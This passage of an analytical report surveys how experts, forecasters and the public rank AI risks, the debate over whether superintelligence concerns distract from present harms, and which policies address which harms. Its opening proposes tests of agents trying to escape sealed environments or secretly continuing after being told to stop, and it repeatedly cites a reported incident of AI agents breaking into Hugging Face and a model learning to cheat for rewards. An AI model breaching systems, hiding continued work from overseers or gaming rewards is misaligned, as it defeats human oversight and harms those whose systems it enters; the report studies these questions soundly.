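Researchers should also count attempted breaches, because better security will reduce the number of companies that agents break into even if the agents try as hard as before. Testers could put each new generation of models in the same sealed environment, with the same instructions, and record how often agents tried to get out. A falling rate would suggest that developers were learning to train the behaviour away, while a rate that rose with ability would suggest that the problem was growing, even if security was preventing breaches. The testers would also have to check that the models could not tell they were in a test.

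Testing how agents respond to an order to stop would also be informative. In July, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to leave Hugging Face alone, because the company did not yet know they were there. Testers could let agents begin something forbidden in a simulation and then have a person tell them to stop. If the agents stopped at once and did not start again when the person seemed to have gone, they would look like badly directed tools. If they agreed but carried on in secret, their behavior would be much harder to explain by negligence.

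The cause may also lie in particular parts of training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether developers can trace such behaviour to specific training runs, and whether the planned remedies would remove the cause. OpenAI suspects that its model learned to cheat because cheating earned rewards, and learned to collaborate from exercises in teamwork. It could check this by training similar models without those rewards or exercises and giving them the same tests. If the behaviour disappeared, that would suggest a fault developers can find and repair. If it still arose in some other way, that would support MIRI's claim that today's methods do not let developers choose a system's goals. To check the result, outsiders would need the records from May and June, when the behaviour first appeared, and from the week of the attack.

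## How experts and the public rank the risks

People who agree about what causes a harm can still disagree about how much it matters. After the Hugging Face breach, some readers concluded that misaligned agents were a serious danger, while Jerry Kaplan still put the chance of extinction close to zero. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks, using the AI Risk Repository's categories.

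The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity gives junior researchers less reason to defer to famous ones. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make sensible efforts at a reasonable cost.

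| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Misuse, misalignment or accident |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Misuse |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Structural |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | AI system |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | Structural |
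| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | AI system |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11–19% | 11% | Structural |
| Fraud and scams | 5–18% | 5–10% | Misuse |

The ranges are bounds derived from other results. With mitigations, the experts estimated every risk at 5% or more, but only five above 10%. Their estimates for most risks also fell by at most about eight percentage points between the two scenarios. The last column uses this report's own terms.

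No single type of cause dominates the top of the table. Misalignment and weapons both rank high, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is dangerous only in the hands of bad people, or that misalignment is the only concern.

### Weapons and dangerous capabilities

The two highest estimates measure different things, though they sound alike. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for instance by writing malware or designing a biological weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers a system's ability to do things like deceive people, break into computers or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident.

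Suppose a model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. If a terrorist uses it to cause a blackout, the harm belongs in the weapons category. The same blackout doesn't belong there if an agent causes it while trying to pass a test, because nobody used the agent as a weapon, but the agent's ability to cause a blackout is still a dangerous capability. Saeri and colleagues accept that the two categories overlap, and that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

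The top estimate therefore can't settle the argument over causes. Michael Huemer, who thinks misuse is the greater catastrophic risk, could attribute most of the 21.5% to misuse, and MIRI could attribute most of it to misalignment. Comparing weapons (21%) with misalignment (about 17%) is more useful, and slightly favours Huemer's view. But the 95% confidence interval for weapons runs from about 15% to 27.5%, so the difference may be due to chance. The experts also finished answering eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some might now give misalignment a higher number.

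The label "false information" is misleading in another way. The category is meant for inadvertent falsehoods, but some experts evidently had deliberate deception in mind. One justified a high rating by describing how scammers have adopted AI, and another mentioned false information that keeps fascist governments in power, so the 12.8% is probably partly an estimate of misuse.

### What counts as a catastrophe

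A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas. The top level included very different outcomes, such as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, and intangible harms like the global collapse of democracy. Most people would rather lose $100 billion than a million lives, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

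The financial threshold matters most for fraud. At the 2025 rate, Americans' reported losses to online crime would pass $100 billion in five years without any single catastrophic event. AI fraud could also reach the threshold through millions of separate thefts, but it would have to grow a great deal or be very large in other countries, because complaints that mention AI account for only about 4% of those reported losses.

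At least one expert added up losses over time and doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation "below $100B in 5 years". An expert who held the same beliefs but pictured a single disaster would have given a lower number. The averages may therefore combine answers about total losses with answers about sudden events.

The 17% for misalignment covers any disobedient system that does enough damage, including many small failures. One expert warned that even misalignment well short of a catastrophe could cost billions of dollars across many agents. Another doubted that any AI tool was advanced enough to form its own goals. The experts' estimates can't be compared with MIRI's "upward of 90%", because none of them is for extinction, while MIRI's figure is for human extinction if governments do not intervene.

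The estimates also should not be added together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would sum to more than 180%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, if a company rushed out a model that criminals used to shut down hospitals across a continent, that one disaster could count under competition, dangerous capabilities, weapons and poor governance.

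### How the experts' own fields affect the ranking

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. That qualified 125 people to rate misalignment, 93 to rate fraud and 66 to rate inequality and unemployment, and these groups only partly overlapped. If researchers who study misalignment tend to be more worried in general than those who study fraud, misalignment will look worse even if the two dangers are equal. People may also choose to study a risk because it worries them.

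Saeri and colleagues also asked respondents to pick, from the 24 risks, up to three that most concerned them, which avoids this problem. The three most common choices among experts were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had each picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have picked each one. They therefore picked even the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict.

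The top five risks were also close in average severity, ranging only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Risks with similar averages can still differ in their chance of catastrophe. A risk with an even chance of minor (2) or catastrophic (5) harm averages 3.5, and so does one with an even chance of substantial (3) or severe (4) harm. This is how false information can rank fifth by average severity with a much lower chance of catastrophe than dangerous capabilities.

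### What mitigation would change

The experts thought mitigation would help much more with some risks than others. With mitigation, their estimate for misalignment fell by about half, to 9%, and their estimate for competition fell by more than half. Their estimate for inequality and unemployment with mitigation was 11%, higher than for misalignment.

This might mean that misalignment is easier to address than unemployment, perhaps because better training and testing could reduce it, while unemployment depends on how a whole economy shares its gains. Saeri and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the risks that remained high, but they also note that a higher initial estimate can drop by more. They did not ask which measures would work, and "pragmatic" may have meant a new law to one expert and better software to another.

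The experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly every risk, they held governments and developers of general-purpose AI highly responsible, although they thought users and the public were the most vulnerable. They took this view even of malicious use, where a user does the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan, who don't want the law to burden companies for what malicious users do, would presumably object. One of the experts did object, comparing the companies to knife makers. The expert wrote that if we held knife makers responsible for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives, and criminals would use clubs instead.

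### Much lower numbers from forecasters

Specialists in a risk may not be good at predicting it. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

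Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Their own panel's highest estimate is at least 60 times as large. But the tournaments set a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. It is much easier to imagine AI causing $100 billion in losses than killing a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues say their estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting websites.

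We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the threshold and how much from the groups' different beliefs. Researchers could find out by asking both groups both questions. If superforecasters also gave misalignment a 17% chance of causing $100 billion in damage by 2030, the groups would agree more than they appear to. If superforecasters said 1%, the gap would come from different beliefs.

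### A break-even probability

An unlikely risk can still be important if the loss would be large enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI fraud is certain to cost $10 billion a year for ten years, or $100 billion in total, and that a misaligned system might cause a single loss of $10 trillion in the same period. The expected loss from the misaligned system is $10 trillion multiplied by the probability that the loss occurs, so at a probability of 1% it equals the $100 billion lost to fraud. Above this *break-even probability*, the misaligned system has the larger expected loss.

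A government also needs to know what its money would achieve. Let *C* be the certain loss and *L* the loss if a possible disaster happens. Suppose a given budget could either prevent a share *a* of the certain loss or reduce the probability of the disaster by a share *b*. The two uses do equal good when that probability is *aC* / (*bL*).

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
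| No change | 1% |
| Fraud costs $40 billion a year | 4% |
| The possible loss is $1 trillion | 10% |
| The possible loss is $100 trillion | 0.1% |
| The budget prevents half the fraud, or reduces the chance of disaster by a tenth | 5% |

The last row shows why someone might reasonably put fraud first while thinking a disaster is fairly likely. Police and banks already know some ways to stop fraud, but nobody knows how much a given amount of alignment research would reduce the chance of a disaster. The Delphi study estimates probability but not *a* or *b*.

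The example leaves out a lot. Money is a poor measure of extinction, and some people would pay extra to avoid even a small chance of an irreversible loss. Others would put more weight on victims who are suffering now. But the example does show how a probability can help people make decisions. A commenter on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter makes the same point, that people only really care about the probability of doom as it relates to specific decisions. He would begin by working out the probability at which each decision changes.

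### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on estimates like these. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction through AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

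A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about very unlikely events. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Such rare events make up so little of what forecasters predict that telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

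They also expect the errors to be mostly overestimates, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. They object partly on democratic grounds, because a government that restricts what people may do with AI owes them an explanation, and an expert's guess of 10% is a weak one. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

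This objection is strong against extinction estimates but weaker against some of the numbers in the Delphi study. Researchers have years of data on fraud and cybercrime, and they can check some of the predictions within five years. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without such a record, including misalignment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A reader of their essay notes that companies make AI controllable partly because customers want products that work. This makes it hard to say what "no additional mitigation" would mean in the study's scenarios.

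Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. She works for the forecasting website Metaculus and argues that probabilities are useful even for unique events and can inform policy. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase it.

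Setting priorities also assumes some estimate of how likely each risk is, even an unwritten one. In the first version of the invented example, an official who spends her whole budget on fraud because it is the larger expected loss is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement too when they observe that governments rightly don't worry much about alien invasions, which makes sense only if an invasion is very unlikely. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that her 15% estimate of doom made her an optimist, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a figure of roughly 0.015%.

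This reply shows that officials can't avoid estimates, but it doesn't make the published ones reliable. Often a rough estimate is enough. If the break-even probability is 0.1% and every serious estimate is well above it, officials don't need to know whether the true figure is 2% or 5%. The decision is harder if the break-even probability is 1% and estimates fall on both sides of it, as they did in the 2022 tournament, where the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Those are estimates of extinction by 2100, so they don't fit the example exactly, but a spread like that would leave the decision open. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that help either way is most useful in such cases, though an official with a limited budget may still have to choose between two of those policies.

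### What the public worries about

Members of the public tend to mention jobs first. In Anthropic's late 2025 US survey of 51,993 people, 64% said they feared job loss, 56% feared dependence on AI for thinking, and 52% feared misinformation, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* also describes job loss as a top concern in open-ended responses, followed by deepfakes and the difficulty of knowing what is true.

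YouGov (2026) found in February 2026 that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Gallup (2026) reports rising concern about this. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, that asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited. Concern had grown over the years, including among young adults, and so had worry about job loss.

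People worry much less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey published in March, seven in ten American adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. But only 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI "may make your job obsolete", up from 21% a year earlier. Both answers could be reasonable, since workers with secure jobs may expect others to lose theirs, but most people could also be too optimistic about themselves.

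A 2025 poll comes closer to comparing worry about jobs with worry about loss of control. According to the news website Futurism, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed more than 4,400 American adults and found that 71% worried about AI putting too many people permanently out of work, while 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond our control. But someone who expected layoffs that no government could stop might agree with the second statement as readily as someone who feared a disobedient superintelligence, so the wording doesn't separate the two dangers.

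Unlike the experts' estimates, these percentages measure how many people are worried. A poll finding that 71% of people worry about mass unemployment does not show how likely they think it is, or whether they would spend more on preventing it than on preventing fraud. The polls also cannot show whether fear of superintelligence makes people care less about jobs. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that question with experiments.

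A more useful poll would describe two events in neutral terms. In one, AI eliminates a tenth of the country's jobs within ten years. In the other, a company loses control of an AI system and can't regain it. Pollsters could ask the same people how likely each event is, how bad it would be, and how they would divide $100 of public money between preventing the two. Someone who thought the job losses far more likely might still put most of the money into preventing the loss of control.

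## Whether attention to superintelligence takes attention from present harms

In 2023, *Nature*'s editorial and other critics claimed that attention to superintelligence distracts from present harms. That claim could be about what people worry about or how they spend money. These can change separately, so each needs its own test. For example, someone who puts $80 of a $100 public budget into preventing a loss of control over AI has only $20 left for preventing unemployment, but she may worry about unemployment as much as before.

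The claim that attention to superintelligence takes attention from present harms has at least four testable forms. Talk of superintelligence might make the public less concerned about present harms, lead researchers to study something else, divert money from organisations that work on present harms, or take up time that lawmakers would have spent on those harms. Evidence about one form doesn't settle the others, because these resources aren't equally limited. A voter can worry about a second danger without worrying less about the first, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

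### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how these narratives affect public concern. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks to society and a third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

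The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each of them. In Study 2, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, because they realised that the first question might mix up the two. Study 3 included all three questions. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group.

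| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone, so they adjusted their results to allow for this. After the adjustment, only both figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were clearly different from zero. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1 they also made people think it more capable of causing immediate harms, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from those harms.

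The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and Study 3 did not replicate the fall. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely in that study. But the two studies differed. All participants in Study 3 were American, and they rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. Repeating Study 2 in Britain would show whether British readers react differently.

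The impact ratings are also the hardest to interpret. Participants thought existential risks would have about as much impact as immediate ones, although extinction would presumably be worse than any amount of misinformation. They may not have imagined extinction literally. They rated immediate risks well above existential ones on likelihood and capability, even after reading the headlines about existential risks.

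### What the headlines could not test

These ratings measure concern, and people can be concerned about several risks at once. A participant could give every risk a ten. An experiment that made people divide a fixed budget among the risks might have had a different result.

The participants also read the headlines only once. In the British experiments on persuasion, a single conversation with a persuasive AI lost most of its effect within months, and the effect of five headlines may fade faster. Years of coverage could have a larger effect, or people could get used to it.

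*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of the effect of longer exposure. An audience at Harvard University heard a talk about existential risk from AI and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the risk, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. But people who attend such a talk, and whose median estimate is already 50%, are unlike most of the public. The organisers of a similar event could test for distraction by also asking the audience about fraud and job loss before and after.

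Even a much longer experiment on the public would not show how funders and lawmakers behave. A senator's priorities depend on party leaders, lobbyists and the committee calendar as well as on her opinions. A foundation has a fixed budget and a board that must approve it. An editor might run a front-page story about superintelligence instead of an investigation into fraud, and readers can't react to a story they never see. Hoes and Gilardi chose what their participants read, so they could not measure what editors leave out.

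When the study came out, Arvind Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He similarly distinguished the opinions of individuals, which the study measured, from the coalitions that try to influence policy. He didn't think the fear about coalitions had come true either, because campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they generally refused to work together.

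### Two research fields that seldom meet

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are in academic research. They started with about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 about either subject. They associate safety with robustness, control and existential risk, and ethics with fairness, accountability and present social harms. By their keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed.

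Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking the fields. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and could easily break down.

The second figure is less striking than it looks, because a few prolific people hold most such networks together. When the researchers shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the same 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. About half of the authors with two or more papers had also published work that matched keywords from both fields. The fields are separate, but they overlap more than the 83.1% suggests.

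AI ethics and AI safety researchers may be separate groups and still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Researchers in both fields worry about systems whose decisions nobody can explain, misleading tests of what AI can do, and weak governance, but they often approach these problems differently. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant appeal, while a safety researcher may want to know what is happening inside the network so that engineers can control it.

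Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model classify how each paper treated the other field, and checked some of its classifications themselves. About 95% of the papers hardly engaged with the other field. Only 59 seriously tried to connect the two, and 32 set out to discredit the other side. Of those 32, 26 were ethics papers, which were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do this. The public quarrel about distraction therefore takes up very little of the academic literature.

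None of this shows that one field takes resources from the other. Dentists and heart surgeons seldom write papers together, but that isn't evidence that they compete for money. Roytburg and Miller say that separate funding streams help keep the fields apart. If so, a new grant for safety research is less likely to have come out of the budget for ethics.

Competition is more plausible where both fields draw on the same people. A student who writes her doctoral thesis on how to control a superintelligence can't spend the same four years on bias in hiring software. To find out how often superintelligence research draws students away from present harms, researchers would have to ask new doctoral students in the field what they would have studied otherwise. Some would say bias, but others might say computer games or protein folding, and those students would not have worked on present harms anyway.

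### Grants and agendas

Some older evidence comes from funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $114,000 a year in a 2021 grant and about $443,000 a year in a grant from August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000 over the same period. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over how many years.

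These grants make it unlikely that attention to existential risk caused an immediate collapse in funding for present harms. But foundations may take months to approve a grant, so they may have chosen some of these before the statement. The grants are also three years old, and priorities could have changed slowly since then.

Funding for present harms can also rise by less than it would have without attention to superintelligence. Suppose two similar foundations each spend $10 million a year on present harms. One starts to fund work on superintelligence, and three years later it spends $12 million a year on present harms. The other never funds superintelligence and by then spends $15 million. The first foundation may be spending $3 million a year less on present harms than it otherwise would have.

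The evidence on political agendas is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 when existential risk was prominent in the news, still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job loss. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. A few days after the order, the British government held its AI summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four discussions about risks were related to existential risk and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

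The summit is better evidence for crowding out, because its timetable was fixed and present harms got a small part of it. Its organisers answered that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with misinformation, discrimination and automation. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies and governments do the work. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the summit, now also leaves bias and privacy to other assessments.

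*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British members of Parliament from several parties to back AI safety measures. Meanwhile, ministers kept adding offences to the Online Safety Act, which deals with present harms on the internet, and a general AI bill stalled. Since the law on present harms was the one that made progress, it is hard to argue that superintelligence was using up Parliament's time.

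The same post says that AI companies and their allies had more than 530 meetings with British ministers and outnumbered all other voices by 8.7 to 1. If that is right, campaigners on both sides compete mainly with the industry for ministers' time. Industry lobbying can also explain delays that look like the result of distraction. For instance, it may be why the European Union postpones some duties under its AI Act and not others.

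### Whether worries add up or compete

People who think the two worries complement each other argue that learning one more reason to fear a technology seldom makes its other dangers look smaller. The results of Study 1 fit this, since the headlines about existential risk also raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause immediate harms.

Google searches from 2022 and 2023 give weak support to the same idea. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, after allowing for general interest in AI. Searches for copyright fell by about the same amount, but people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. Most other topics hardly changed. A news story could have driven several of these searches at once, so the figures don't show that one interest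 caused another.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that testing, incident reporting and independent oversight would help with both present harms and superintelligence risk, although it calls this its least proven claim. For example, a rule requiring companies to report incidents might reveal both a gang's use of a chatbot for fraud and an AI agent's escape from a test.

The argument that superintelligence takes attention from present AI harms starts with the premise that attention is limited. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a whole society can fix on one subject because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. But they worried mainly that other global dangers, such as climate change and pandemics, would lose attention. That could happen without reducing attention to present AI harms.

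Attention to present harms can also take attention from superintelligence. Yudkowsky has complained that smaller present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. A politician who has passed a law on deepfakes may feel he has dealt with AI for this parliament. The headline experiments provide little evidence about this, because Hoes and Gilardi designed them to test how headlines about existential risk affect concern about immediate harms.

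Remedies for different harms sometimes conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. A developer facing this conflict has to choose how much toxicity and how much bias to accept, no matter how much attention both problems receive.

### Which messages move people

Warnings about extinction seem to grip people less than other warnings about AI, which isn't what we might expect if extinction were displacing present harms in the public mind. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they came fourth of six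 among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. It also measured preferences between messages. Respondents had to pick a least compelling message every time, so a message that ranked last may still have moved some of them. A high ranking also doesn't guarantee that a message will lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

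A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms and measured their willingness to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job loss 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

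The post adds that about 300 people joined a protest against extinction risk in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march.

Concern about loss of control may even have fallen. The post cites a survey in which it dropped from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation that ran that survey, say concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls. The wording of the questions may explain the difference.

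Present harms can also make existential risk more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which Americans reacted to a script about AI that began with jobs, privacy and harm to children and then turned to catastrophe. In July the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which conservatives did not find convincing. In August it used the story of the Hugging Face breach instead, and both conservatives and liberals began to find catastrophic risks plausible.

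Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the breach may not fully explain the difference in responses, and focus groups are too small to represent a country. Still, participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wanted those policies would not have had to choose between the two kinds of concern.

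These studies suggest that attention to superintelligence is unlikely to distract the public from present harms, because most people find extinction a weak reason to act. Lawmakers may be different, since a small team in Britain won over a hundred of them with warnings that had little appeal to the public. If distraction does happen, it is therefore more likely in parliaments and foundations, where there is also the least evidence about it.

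### Data that would settle the matter

To test whether attention to superintelligence reduces public concern about present harms, researchers could show one group regular news about superintelligence for several months, then ask that group and a comparison group to divide a fixed sum among preventing loss of control of AI, fraud, job loss and dangers unrelated to AI. The unrelated dangers are needed to show where any extra money for superintelligence came from. Such a study need not be very expensive. Social Change Lab's funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk* budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for message experiments, though a study lasting months would cost more.

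Testing whether superintelligence draws funding away from present harms would require collecting every AI grant that large foundations and public research agencies have made since about 2018, and sorting the grants by the harm they address. Researchers could then check whether funders that took up superintelligence went on to spend less on present harms than similar funders that didn't. They would also need to know whether the new money came from donors who would otherwise have given to AI ethics, or from people who would have funded unrelated causes such as malaria nets or an art museum.

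Lawmakers' time is easier to observe, because parliaments publish their agendas. Researchers could count the hours that committees spent on fraud, elections and employment before and after a surge of interest in superintelligence, such as the one after the Hugging Face breach. They should also count the bills that committees dropped or postponed, and interview the staff who decided. The distraction claim would be true of a parliament if fraud hearings stopped while hearings on rogue agents increased, and did not resume later. It would be false there if the committees found extra time or took it from subjects unrelated to AI, even if a local foundation had cut its grants.

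## Which laws and safeguards address which kind of harm

A parliament that has time to address both fraud and disobedient AI agents still has to decide whether one measure can deal with both. Some safeguards work against harms with different causes, while others work against only one. A smoke alarm is useful whether a faulty heater or an arsonist starts the fire, but a strong lock on the front door helps only against the arsonist.

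Measures against AI harms divide in a similar way. Some, such as arresting thieves, address only intentional harm, while those that detect trouble or limit damage may help whatever the cause.

### Eight measures compared

| Measure | Misuse | Structural harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment checks | Stop transfers requested by an impostor, but not by a thief the victim trusts | No effect on job loss | Might slow a system that needed money |
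| Content labelling | Helps against deception if the maker cooperates | May preserve some trust in genuine recordings | No effect |
| Worker support | Little effect | Reduces the cost of job loss without preventing it | No effect |
| Model evaluations | Show how much a model would help criminals | Reveal little about what employers will do | Can expose disobedience, unless the system hides it |
| Incident reporting | Spreads news of criminals' methods | Misses gradual changes | Gives a warning, if the developer notices the incident |
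| Liability | Encourages companies to add safeguards, but may not reach the criminal | Weak when nobody has broken a rule | Encourages care, but cannot undo a permanent loss |
| Access limits | Keep the best models from some criminals | Little effect on lawful employers | Restrict what a system can reach, until it finds a way round them |
| Limits on more capable systems | Leave today's tools in criminals' hands | Give workers and governments more time | Prevent or delay the danger, if every developer complies |

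Calling a number the fraudster did not supply would have saved Arup's money. This check does less for victims who want to pay, such as investors, because the fake broker they call will reassure them. Investment fraud made up about 71% of the losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025. If banks delayed large payments to new accounts, an investor's family would at least have time to ask questions.

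Labels work only when the harm depends on someone believing the content. A voter may disregard a video once she learns it is synthetic. But a label does little for a woman whose colleagues share a fake nude image of her, because they may already know it is fake. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, as saying that transparency about such images is far from enough.

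A company can limit access to an AI model in two ways. It can restrict who uses the model, for instance by checking customers' identities before offering them hacking tools. This hinders misuse, but it would not have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A company can also restrict what the model can reach, such as the internet. This limits the damage a disobedient agent can do, but it won't stop a fraudster who only needs the model to write a persuasive letter.

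Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so liability gives it at most a hundredth of the incentive it should have.

Liability also applies only when something has gone wrong. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers defective software, so a clerk who loses her job to software that works has no claim under it.

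### The European code for powerful models

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how to fulfil them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

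artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes the code's safety chapter, which names four risks that developers must always assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

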